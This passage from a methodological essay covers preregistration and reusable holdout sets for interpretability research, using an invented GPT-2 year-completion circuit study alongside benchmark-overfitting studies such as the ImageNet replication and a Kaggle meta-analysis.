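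Rubin's distinction splits the year-completion claim into two parts. The first is that some attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence. This must be true because only attention heads move information between positions, and the team could have deduced it from the design of GPT-2 small before or after the search. The second is that these four heads do it. That part comes entirely from the search, so the search results can't also confirm it.

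Choi defends preregistration through predictivism, the view that data support a theory better if the theory predicted them than if it merely accommodated them. Most predictivists care about whether the data were used to build the theory, not about which came first in itself. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, yet it strongly supported the theory because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. On this view, a registration is evidence that the data were not used to form the hypothesis.

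Choi illustrates one benefit with an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Peter correctly predicts 99 coin flips in advance, while Adel watches the same flips and writes them down. Both then predict heads on flip 100. Their lists are identical, but Peter's prediction deserves far more trust. The odds of getting 99 flips right by luck are about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so he must have a reliable method. A registry that includes a researcher's failures as well as successes shows how reliable their methods are. It can also expose selective reporting. For example, 20 reported flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails look like a pattern, but they are less convincing if the registry shows that 35 were planned, because 15 results are missing.

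The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives another reason, which is that a hypothesis gains support only from a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. A plan lets readers judge whether the test could have done so. According to Maziarz, Rubin has since objected that this works only if researchers are not allowed to deviate from the plan. But if they report a deviation openly, readers can still judge the test for themselves. Choi concedes that people can also register a plan after seeing the results, but argues that a registry only needs to give some protection.

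Maziarz accepts that a perfect plan would make an individual result trustworthy, but doubts that such plans would make a whole literature reliable. Results often depend on small design decisions, and journals reward novelty, so researchers can register the design most likely to give a new result. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. A drug company, for example, might register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Even if no one does this, when 20 teams register the same test of an effect that doesn't exist, on average one of them should find it.

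This objection also applies to circuits. The year-completion team could register only a patching test, which it knows will favour its four heads, and follow the plan perfectly. The best reply is that a team can register many analyses instead of one, as Mahale did. Maziarz also suggests multiverse methods as a remedy. Interpretability has an advantage over medicine, where nobody can put the same patients through a second trial. Two interpretability teams with conflicting registered results can swap scripts and run both designs on the same network.

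### A registration for the year-completion study

Maziarz quotes a definition of the ideal plan as specific, precise and exhaustive: it covers every step, allows one reading of each, and rules out additional steps. For a mechanistic claim, that means fixing the behaviour, prompts, intervention, expected effect, threshold for failure and code. The invented team might register this:

| Item | Entry |
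|---|---|
| Claim | Four attention heads, listed by layer and number, carry the start year to the end of the sentence in GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | After "The [noun] lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the same sentence with other start years, the model prefers later endings |
| Prompts | 500 new sentences from an attached file, with start years from 1902 to 1998 and 50 nouns, including those the team dropped earlier; no exclusions |
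| Test A | Patch the other 140 heads from the 1901 version of each sentence |
| Test B | Patch only the four heads from the 1901 version |
| Measure | Average probability difference, as a percentage of the unpatched model's |
| Expected result | 85% in test A and 20% in test B |
| Failure | Below 75% in test A, above 40% in test B, or any of 99 random sets of four heads doing at least as well in test A |
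| No verdict | The unpatched model's probability difference is below 50% |
| Code | The complete script, with the model file, software versions and random seed |

The team expects slightly less than its earlier 88%, because it chose heads that did well on the earlier sentences. It set the threshold at 75% because it judged that "these four heads carry the year" would be misleading below that. Another team might choose 80%, but either threshold is better than one chosen after seeing a result of 77%.

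Random variation between sentences is a minor concern. If the percentage retained had a standard deviation of 30 points across sentences, the average of 500 would have a standard error of only 1.3 points, so a true value of 85% would almost never produce an average below 75%. If the four heads were no better than a random set, they would have a 1% chance of coming first out of 100. But Shi and colleagues showed that beating random circuits is a low bar, so the percentages matter more than this ranking.

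If the team expects other components to compensate for the patched heads in test B, it has to say so in the plan and state how it will measure the compensation. Otherwise it could blame any failure on compensation.

Both tests measure whether the heads matter, but the team also claims that the heads carry the year. A third test could check this by patching the four heads' outputs from a 1973 sentence into a 1943 sentence. If the claim is right, the model should largely avoid endings from 44 to 73. The team could predict that the total probability of those endings will fall by at least half. That prediction would not follow from a vague claim that the heads are important.

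Before registering its prediction, the team should run its script on two sets of invented numbers, one where four heads produce nearly all of the effect and one where twenty heads contribute equally. If the script returns the same result for both, the test is useless.

### Registered predictions about networks

Some researchers already register predictions about networks. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it and test it on new models. Then they alter the mechanism directly, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in different conditions without readjusting any settings.

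Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The mechanism involved dimensions of that memory that stay the same whatever the input. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds. In the prediction test on 300 fresh models, precision was 97.8% (the share of flagged models that were flagged correctly) and recall was 92.0% (the share of relevant models that were flagged). All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke the behaviour, and the claim held in all 160 tests at a scale 12.5 times larger.

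The 13 failures may be the most useful result for other researchers. Without fixed thresholds, a team could have reworded some of those hypotheses until they fit the results. But the procedure is for claims about a population of models, such as whether networks of a certain kind tend to use a mechanism. It isn't designed for claims about a single network, such as one about four heads in GPT-2 small.

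In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fixed four thresholds for a complete description of a small transformer trained to match brackets. McCann tested the description on the original network, then on four retrained copies that kept the original's input and output weights.

| What McCann compared | Threshold | Original network | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the expected outputs and the network's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
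| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

The original network missed the threshold for outputs by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. That network's passes on the other three tests mean little. The final description was the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights could not differ from the network's. McCann had planned to predict the effects of patching from gradients, but across five networks the correlation between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to a method that is mathematically guaranteed to give the measured effect, apart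 from rounding, so the test could no longer fail.

McCann explains all this openly and treats the retrained networks as the real test, where three of the four thresholds were missed every time. The example shows that fixing a threshold in advance does little unless the measure is fixed too. McCann calls a change to the training penalty the project's one deviation from its plan, but the paper also discloses a new prediction method, a new kind of description and a test sample a tenth of the planned size.

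Predictions can also come with probabilities. In 2023, a team studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. Team members recorded their predictions throughout the project. Before publishing the results, they invited readers to do the same, for example by giving the probability that a linear probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy.

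Readers' forecasts show whether a finding is surprising. If most outsiders expect the probe to work, its success adds little to what people already believed. The team had already finished the experiments, but the forecasts were still predictions for anyone who had not seen the results. Some questions were too vague to score fairly. One was whether the network plans towards a single objective "in some reasonable sense", so the answer depends on who judges it.

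A larger set of predictions comes from Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models that learned to follow "Sue cried because" with "she", then lost the rule later in the same training run. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. One failed by only 0.008. They had a theory of how common a rule must be in the training text for a model to keep it, but both of its ranking predictions failed, and they reported that the exact boundary remains unexplained. They set the rules for unscoreable predictions beforehand. A broken measurement shouldn't count either way, but researchers who defined the category after seeing the results could use it to excuse failed predictions.

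Other machine-learning papers have published similar tallies. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), 7 of 14 predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. *LawKAN* (2026) lists 130 registered entries, of which 83 met their thresholds and 29 were refuted. These success rates are far below the 96% in ordinary psychology articles, which suggests that the researchers made predictions that could fail. But they chose to register their predictions, so the figures don't show what would happen if every interpretability team had to.

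Registering a prediction does not ensure that the result will hold beyond the data tested. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered its main predictions about Mamba-2, a language model design without standard attention, and labelled later controls as post hoc. When the researchers repeated part of the work on a second collection of text, they learned that one finding held only on the first.

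### Experiments that take seconds

Maziarz quotes a definition of a preregistration as a plan "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analyzed". A psychologist can often meet this standard by registering the plan before collecting any data. But anyone can already run GPT-2 small on any sentence. The year-completion team could test its 500 sentences in seconds or minutes, try another 50 versions of the plan, and register the one that worked, and the registration would look the same as an honest one.

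To date a plan, researchers often publish its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. A hash held by a third party proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. Many current records don't even prove the date. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its hashes are local records, not entries in an outside registry. *LawKAN* publishes its list of predictions and outcomes, but only editors and reviewers can request the dated journal behind it.

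A written plan for testing a stored model is useful to researchers who want to avoid fooling themselves, and it lets readers see later changes to the plan, but it gives little protection against someone who runs the test first. Registered reports could reduce the temptation to do this, because researchers gain less from knowing the result early if a journal has already agreed to publish either way. Reviewers could also add tests that the team had not considered, but the team could run those too before agreeing to them.

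A stronger remedy is to predict results on a model that doesn't exist yet. Li and Sreedhar chose three random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other random choices, before training any models with them. They have since trained the models but say they have not evaluated them, and their registered predictions are still untested. Now that the models exist, readers have to trust that claim. They wouldn't have to if an outside group trained the models after the registration date and kept them until the test.

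Li and Sreedhar's models have 11.5 million parameters, so training a few more takes little compute. Many groups could also train models the size of GPT-2 small, which is about ten times as large, but few could retrain a leading commercial model to check one claim. Researchers could avoid retraining by registering a prediction about a model that a company has announced but not released. Outsiders could not have tested the prediction before it was registered, although the company's own staff could have.

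Testing on a new model also changes the claim being tested. Training from another seed can put the same function in different heads, and McCann's predictions about individual components transferred poorly even between networks that shared their input and output weights. The year-completion team therefore could not register the numbers of its four heads for a new model. It could instead register a plan to search 200 sentences in a fixed way and take the best four heads, with the prediction that they would retain at least 75% on 500 other sentences. Success would show that such heads tend to arise in training, but failure would not prove the claim about GPT-2 small wrong, since that network might be unusual.

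For a claim about one existing network, keeping the prompts secret is more practical. The team registers its choice of heads, its thresholds and its script, and a custodian outside the team writes the test sentences and runs the script. The custodian can publish a hash of the sentences before receiving the plan, to prove that they didn't change afterward. Secrecy adds little if the custodian only puts new nouns and years into a template the team knows, because the team can already have tested thousands of nearly identical sentences.

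The test adds more if the custodian can vary the wording, the century or the order of the clauses. A claim that still holds after such changes is less likely to depend on quirks of the original sentences. The team and the custodian still need to agree beforehand on which changes are allowed. Otherwise, if the four heads failed on price ranges, the team could fairly object that its claim was only about years.

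## Setting data aside and limiting how often it is consulted

Suppose the custodian runs the year-completion team's registered test and reports 71%, below the 75% threshold. The team swaps one of its four heads for another and asks for a second run, which gives 73%. After a few more swaps, the score reaches 76%. The team has never seen the custodian's sentences, but it has now chosen its heads partly because they do well on those sentences. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same process in machine-learning competitions. Once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout set, and the score can keep rising while performance on new data does not.

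In adaptive analysis, each new question depends on earlier answers from the same data. Since 2014, computer scientists have worked out how much adaptive analysis a holdout set can support.

### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how much harm a single adaptive step can do. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) reports that he used tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors, although none was related to it. He fitted a regression, dropped the variables that looked unimportant, and fitted a second regression to the same rows.

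Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran the simulation 1,000 times, each time keeping the variables with a p-value below 0.25. The p-value for the whole regression averaged 0.50 before selection, as expected for pure noise, and 0.011 afterward. About 12 or 13 of the 50 variables would pass this cutoff. That many variables picked at random would explain about 12.5% of the variation in the outcome, but the selected ones explained 31%.

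Selection also exaggerates real effects. Lukacs and colleagues simulated a variable with a true effect of 0.05 and found that a standard selection procedure estimated it at 0.168 on average, because the procedure picked the variable mainly when chance had inflated its apparent effect. The year-completion team allowed for this by predicting 85% on new sentences instead of its earlier 88%.

A second regression on 100 new rows would have exposed Freedman's mistake, and so would a holdout set used once. Using the holdout set repeatedly brings the problem back.

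### An ordinary holdout set that fails

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who uses a holdout set. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin toss, and split them evenly between a training set and a holdout set.

The analyst measured how each variable correlated with the label in both sets, and kept a variable if the two correlations had the same sign and both exceeded 0.01 in magnitude, the typical size of a chance correlation among 10,000 points. The analyst then took the 500 kept variables with the strongest training correlations, flipped the sign of those that correlated negatively, and used the sign of their sum to predict the label. This classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout set, but no better than chance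 on fresh data.

The 63% arises because the final classifier combines many small errors from the checks on the holdout set, each almost harmless by itself. About 5% of the variables, or 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by luck. In the holdout set, each of these is shifted towards the label by an average of 0.015 standard deviations, so by itself it would be right about 50.6% of the time. Over 500 variables the shifts add up to 7.6, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to √500, or 22.4. The total therefore has the right sign 63% of the time.

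When the same analyst consulted the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about four percentage points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables really were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Circuit researchers could easily make the simulated analyst's mistake. A team might test every connection in GPT-2 small on search prompts and holdout prompts, keep those that help on both, and report the circuit's faithfulness on the same holdout prompts. Even if none of the 32,491 connections mattered, about 1,600 would pass a double check like the one above.

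### Thresholdout step by step

Thresholdout is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely. Whoever runs the program sets a threshold *T*, a tolerance *τ* and a budget *B*. It then handles each query as follows:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives every item a score from 0 to 1, such as how closely a proposed circuit matches the full model on a prompt.
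2. If *B* is below 1, the program refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise it computes the average score on the training set and the average score on the holdout set.
4. It adds two random numbers to *T*. One has a typical size of 4*τ* and stays the same until the budget next falls. The other has a typical size of 8*τ* and is new for every query.
5. If the gap between the averages is no larger than this noisy threshold, the program returns the training average. The budget stays the same.
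6. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout average plus a random number with a typical size of 2*τ*. It lowers *B* by one and draws a new long-lasting random number for step 4.

Suppose *T* is 0.04 and a circuit averages 0.88 on the training prompts. If it averages 0.86 on the holdout prompts, the program will usually return 0.88, and the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the holdout average is 0.71, the program will usually return something near 0.71 and use up one unit of the budget. A budget of 25 therefore allows far more than 25 queries if the analyst rarely overfits, although the noise will sometimes use up a unit even when the two averages are close.

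### Why privacy prevents overfitting

The random numbers give Thresholdout a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists devised so that organisations could publish statistics about a group without exposing any of its members. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any single item in the data hardly changes the probability of any result. In the strictest version, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so an ε of 0.05 allows a change of about 5%.

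A circuit overfits a set of prompts when it fits peculiarities that other prompts from the same source don't share. To find such a circuit, a team needs information about the particular prompts in the set. If the answers it gets from consulting the set would have been almost as likely with any one prompt replaced, the team learns very little about any particular prompt. It can still learn about patterns that run through the whole set, since replacing one prompt would not remove them. Such patterns are also likely to appear in new prompts.

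In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why this protection holds over many queries. The analyst cannot extract more information about the data by further analysing the private answers. The information leaked by successive answers adds up predictably, even when each query depends on the last answer. The budget stops the analyst before the total becomes large enough to allow overfitting.

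### What 10,000 prompts allow

Dwork and colleagues give two formulas for the budget, where *n* is the size of the holdout set and *β* is the acceptable probability of failure:

- Linear: *B* = *τ*²*n*
- Quadratic: *B* = *Cτ*⁴*n*² / ln(1/(*τβ*)), where *C* is a constant of at least 1/1400

Both budgets ensure that the holdout average for a query is very likely to be within *τ* of the true average, and the user can choose whichever is larger. With 10,000 holdout prompts and *τ* and *β* both at 0.05, the linear formula gives a budget of 0.0025 × 10,000 = 25 overfitted queries. In the quadratic formula, *τ*⁴*n*² is 625 and ln 400 is about 6, which gives 104*C*. With *C* at 1/1400, that is 0.07, so the formula does not guarantee a budget of even one overfitted query. The quadratic formula gives the larger budget only above about 3.4 million prompts.

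The figure of 25 is also less useful than it looks, because *τ* doesn't include the noise the program adds to its answers. With *τ* at 0.05, that noise has a typical size of 0.1, so a holdout average of 0.85 could easily come back as 0.75. To keep the returned holdout averages within 0.05 of the truth 95% of the time, *τ* would have to be about 0.007, and a budget of 25 would then require about 490,000 prompts.

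Dwork and colleagues do not intend the values in their proof to be used directly. In their simulation, they set *τ* to 0.01, for which the linear formula allows one overfitted query, and used a different kind of noise from the proof. The main evidence that Thresholdout works with 10,000 items is therefore this simulation, which tested one kind of analyst.

Two simpler procedures show how much adaptivity reduces the number of queries a holdout set can answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 738 fresh prompts are enough to answer one query to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The team could therefore divide its 10,000 prompts into 13 batches and answer one query with each, without adding noise and whether or not it had overfitted. If it instead wrote down all its queries before consulting the holdout set, it could use the same 10,000 prompts to answer about 10²⁰ of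 them, with 95% confidence that every answer was within 0.05.

### The quadratic ceiling

A better algorithm could improve the constants, but the number of queries can grow only so fast with the amount of data. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can give valid answers to slightly more than *n*³ adaptive queries from *n* samples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to roughly *n*², which existing algorithms nearly reach. Both results rest on a standard assumption from cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each item has enough attributes, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

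In the proof, a hostile analyst who already knows the population uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample, then asks a question for which those items are unrepresentative. An honest team would not do this, so the ceiling describes the worst case. Thresholdout can answer far more than *n*² queries because it reveals so little when the analyst has not overfitted, but no more than roughly *n*² of those queries can be overfitted.

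### Replies of a single bit

Other methods protect the holdout set by revealing less about each result.

| Method | What the analyst learns | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | The training average, or a noisy holdout average | Overfitted queries |
| SparseValidate | Whether the result holds up | Failed checks |
| Generic Holdout | Whether the hypothesis passes | Passed tests |
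| Ladder | A new best score, or the old one again | Improvements |

Short replies also help with the team's other problem, that it didn't count its analysis choices and so couldn't say how many tests to correct for. Suppose the team can ask 20 pass-or-fail questions and must stop at the first pass. Every reply before the last must then be a fail, so for given search data and a given way of reacting to replies, the team can reach at most 20 hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests is then enough, however many analyses the team considered in private.

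In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok turn this into a general procedure. Researchers explore one part of the data freely and learn only whether each hypothesis passes a test on the other part. If they test at most *s* hypotheses, stop after *k* passes and use a threshold of *p* for each test, the chance of any false discovery is at most *s^k* × *p*. With 20 hypotheses and one pass, a threshold of 0.0025 keeps that chance to at most 5%. Allowing two passes lowers the threshold needed for the same limit to 0.000125. Researchers can then estimate the size of an effect on another small holdout set.

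The analyst in the coin-toss experiment would have learned little under this rule. Almost every variable would have failed a demanding test, and a long list of failures would not have shown which variables to combine. With a test easy enough for about half the variables to pass, the analyst would have used up the permitted passes almost at once. The method suits mechanistic claims if most of them fail, as 13 of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses did.

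SparseValidate, which Dwork and colleagues describe alongside Thresholdout, suits cases where most results hold up. With 10,000 prompts, a tolerance of 0.05 and 100 queries, it allows five failures. It accepts any yes-or-no question, while Thresholdout handles averages. A custodian could therefore rerun a team's whole circuit search on the holdout prompts and report only whether at least three of the same four heads ranked at the top.

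*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a scoring method for competition leaderboards, where participants want the best score. The method compares each submission with the previous best and releases a new, rounded score only if the improvement exceeds a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants can't exploit small fluctuations. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but with the Ladder it grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

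Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the first model's score is accurate to within 2.4 percentage points and the seventh's to within 4.7, with 95% confidence that all the models' scores are within their margins. With 500 items, the margins would be about 7.5 and 15 points.

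This protection weakens when results are judged on several criteria. Researchers often judge a circuit by its size as well as its faithfulness, and may use more than one measure of each. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if users can weight the criteria as they like, the test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback. With feedback on separate tasks, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% with only a combined score. A team that wants Ladder-style protection should therefore combine its measures into one score before it starts. When a holdout set is shared, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound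 under which the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

### Use in practice

These methods appear mostly in research, and routine use is hard to find. When Blum and Hardt wrote about the Ladder, the competition site Kaggle limited how often teams could submit, rounded scores to some extent, and decided the final ranking on separate data. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle contest and found no significant difference between its leaderboard and Kaggle's, because little overfitting had occurred.

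Few researchers will adopt a safeguard if the damage it prevents is usually small. Bertran and colleagues suggest that reuse often does little harm because successful machine-learning strategies are short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room to encode the quirks of a test set. This argument is weaker for a circuit, because specifying 1,000 connections out of 32,491 takes thousands of bits, which leaves much more room to fit quirks. A published search procedure with few settings would reduce that room.

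*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that improve their own code. It proposes giving the agents only accept-or-reject decisions from a reused benchmark. This restriction need not slow progress, since the agents that Bertran and colleagues tested did at least as well with one-bit replies as with full scores.

### When prompts are nearly free

Faithfulness fits the theory of reusable holdouts if researchers can score it on each prompt from 0 to 1. For year completion, they could add 1 to the probability difference and divide by 2. A tolerance of 0.05 on this new scale equals 10 percentage points on the original one, or 12.5 points of performance retained if the full model averages 80%. The team expects 85% of performance to be retained and has set its failure threshold at 75%. Because that gap is only 10 points, the team needs a smaller tolerance than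 the one in the worked example, and therefore even more prompts.

The theory was designed for data that are hard to replace. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) notes that using fresh data at every adaptive step would keep an analysis valid, but that the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of steps and may be prohibitive. For GPT-2 small, however, 100 steps with 738 prompts each would take only 73,800 short prompts, which a program could write and run in minutes. Fresh samples also need no added noise and work with any kind of result.

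Testing on fresh prompts still requires correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) fixes each candidate update before collecting its sample and divides the permitted error among all the candidates and measures. A team studying circuits could do the same.

Sometimes sampling is unnecessary. The team's registered template has 50 nouns and 97 start years, which make only 4,850 different sentences. The team could run all of them and get the exact average for that template, which no holdout method could improve on.

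### One template and one network

Ten thousand sentences from one template include many nouns and years but only one way of writing about time spans. The share of performance that the real greater-than circuit recovered had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across its main template and the three other kinds of prompt described earlier. Four hand-picked prompt types give only a rough idea of this variation, but it is probably much larger than the sampling error within a template.

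Suppose performance retained has a standard deviation of 13 points between templates and 30 points between sentences within a template. If the team uses 500 sentences from one template, the standard error for the average over all templates is about 13 points, and more sentences would hardly reduce it. With 25 sentences from each of 20 templates, the standard error is 3.2 points for the same amount of computation. For a claim meant to hold across wordings, adding templates is therefore more useful than adding sentences to one template.

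A study of one network has a sample size of one if its claim is about networks in general. Testing more prompts on that network can't show how often training produces the same mechanism. If one randomly chosen network passes, the result is compatible, at the 5% level, with a mechanism that arises in only 5% of training runs. Five passes out of five rule out rates below about 55%, and ruling out rates below 90% takes 29 out of 29. A claim only about GPT-2 small doesn't have this problem, because that network is the whole population.

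### Where rationing still pays

Some test data can't be produced on demand. People may have to judge whether a text fits a feature's label. A company may have only a few dozen records of a model doing something dangerous. Training a new network for every hypothesis may cost too much. In each case, a team that uses up its holdout data may not get any more.

These datasets are usually too small for Thresholdout. With 60 items and a tolerance of 0.05, the linear budget is 0.15. The Generic Holdout can still work. Suppose researchers have 60 recorded incidents, each paired with an ordinary transcript, and propose a mechanism that should let them tell from the activations which transcript is the incident. Guessing would be right half the time. For a single attempt at the 5% level, they would need 37 correct answers out of 60. For up to ten attempts, stopping at the first pass, they would need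 41, only four more, provided that they learn only whether they passed. If they saw which pairs they got wrong, they could adjust the next hypothesis to fit those incidents.

Rationing can also make sense when prompts are easy to obtain but hard to run, as when the model is very large or an outside group has limited access to a company's system.

### Splitting the data for the year-completion study

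Templates are scarce in the year-completion study because someone has to write wordings that differ in more than their nouns. The team should therefore split its data by template and use different nouns in each part.

| Part | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | 200 sentences from 10 templates, including the original | Unlimited |
| Checking set | 250 sentences from 10 other templates | Up to ten candidate sets of heads, with pass-or-fail replies, stopping at the first pass |
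| Final set | 500 sentences from 20 more templates | Once, with full results |

The custodian writes the checking and final sets and keeps them secret. Before starting, the team and the custodian agree on which inputs the claim covers, such as any English sentence that gives a start year in the 1900s and stops after the first two digits of the end year. They also agree on the measure and the 75% threshold for both sets.

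With the variation assumed above, the checking set has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A set of heads that truly retains 65% would have about a 1.4% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten such sets of heads passes is at most 14%. That is acceptable for a stage meant to screen out weak candidates before they reach the final set. The final set has a standard error of 3.2 points, so heads that truly retain 65% would pass about once in 1,000 tries, and heads that truly retain 85% would fail about as rarely.

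The custodian reports the final result for each template as well as the average, because an average of 80% could hide two templates on which the heads do nothing. If the heads fail, the team can study those results to find out why. The final set then becomes part of the search data, and the team needs 20 new templates to test the next version of the claim.

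## Collecting a new test set

Setting data aside helps only if a team does it before the search begins. Machine learning benchmarks are shared datasets with a fixed test and a common score. The test sets of the best-known benchmarks had been public for years, and researchers had tuned one model after another against them. To measure how far the scores overstated performance on new data, researchers had to collect a new test set.

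### Rebuilding two image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. After almost a decade of intense research on both, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

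For CIFAR-10, the researchers went back to the larger collection that the original images came from and matched the keywords behind each class. Two graduate students labelled the images using the original instructions. The new test set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the researchers took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked the ones that showed a named object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, which is low for confusing pictures. The researchers then chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test set, which gave 10,000 images.

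Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
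| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place on ImageNet, but the model that overtook it had the same accuracy to one decimal place.

### Why the scores fell

Chance can't explain a fall of 11 points, because a test with 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. The remaining explanations are that researchers fitted their models to the old test images (adaptive overfitting) or that the new images are harder than the old ones.

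Later models lost less accuracy on the new tests than earlier models did. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. If overfitting were responsible for the drops, later models should have lost the most, because they followed more tuning on the same test.

The choice of images made a large difference. Recht and colleagues assembled two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of photographs as their first new test, on which average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. When they took only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, it was 3.2 points lower. When they took the ten most-picked images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. Accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three new tests, even though all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from one source.

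The matched images were harder even though their selection frequencies were the same. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the difference to noise in the matching. The paper compares this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and look like a perfect match, though it is still fair. Similarly, if seven out of ten workers picked an image from Flickr's mixed pool, its true selection frequency was probably a little below 70%, whereas ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

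Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy on the new test set by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. If the correction is right, this effect can't be large on ImageNet.

### 120 competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching a new test set to the old one because they randomly split a single test set into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If a model does better on the public part than on the private part, the gap is due to luck or overfitting.

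*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compares public and private test scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within two percentage points, and scores were about as likely to be higher on the private part as on the public one. Even among the top tenth of entries in the four busiest competitions, one of which had 35,247 submissions, the two scores differed by at most about one point. A more sensitive statistical test found more small discrepancies than chance should produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change who did well.

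The five competitions with larger gaps all had defective or very small test data. One had not really split its data at random. Others had only 90 or 100 items in one part of the test. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. A test set of 10,000 sentences from one template has the same weakness. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and conclude that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reusing the test set.

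Several people worked on both this study and the rebuilt image tests, but the two designs have different weaknesses, and neither showed much overfitting.

### Why reuse did so little harm

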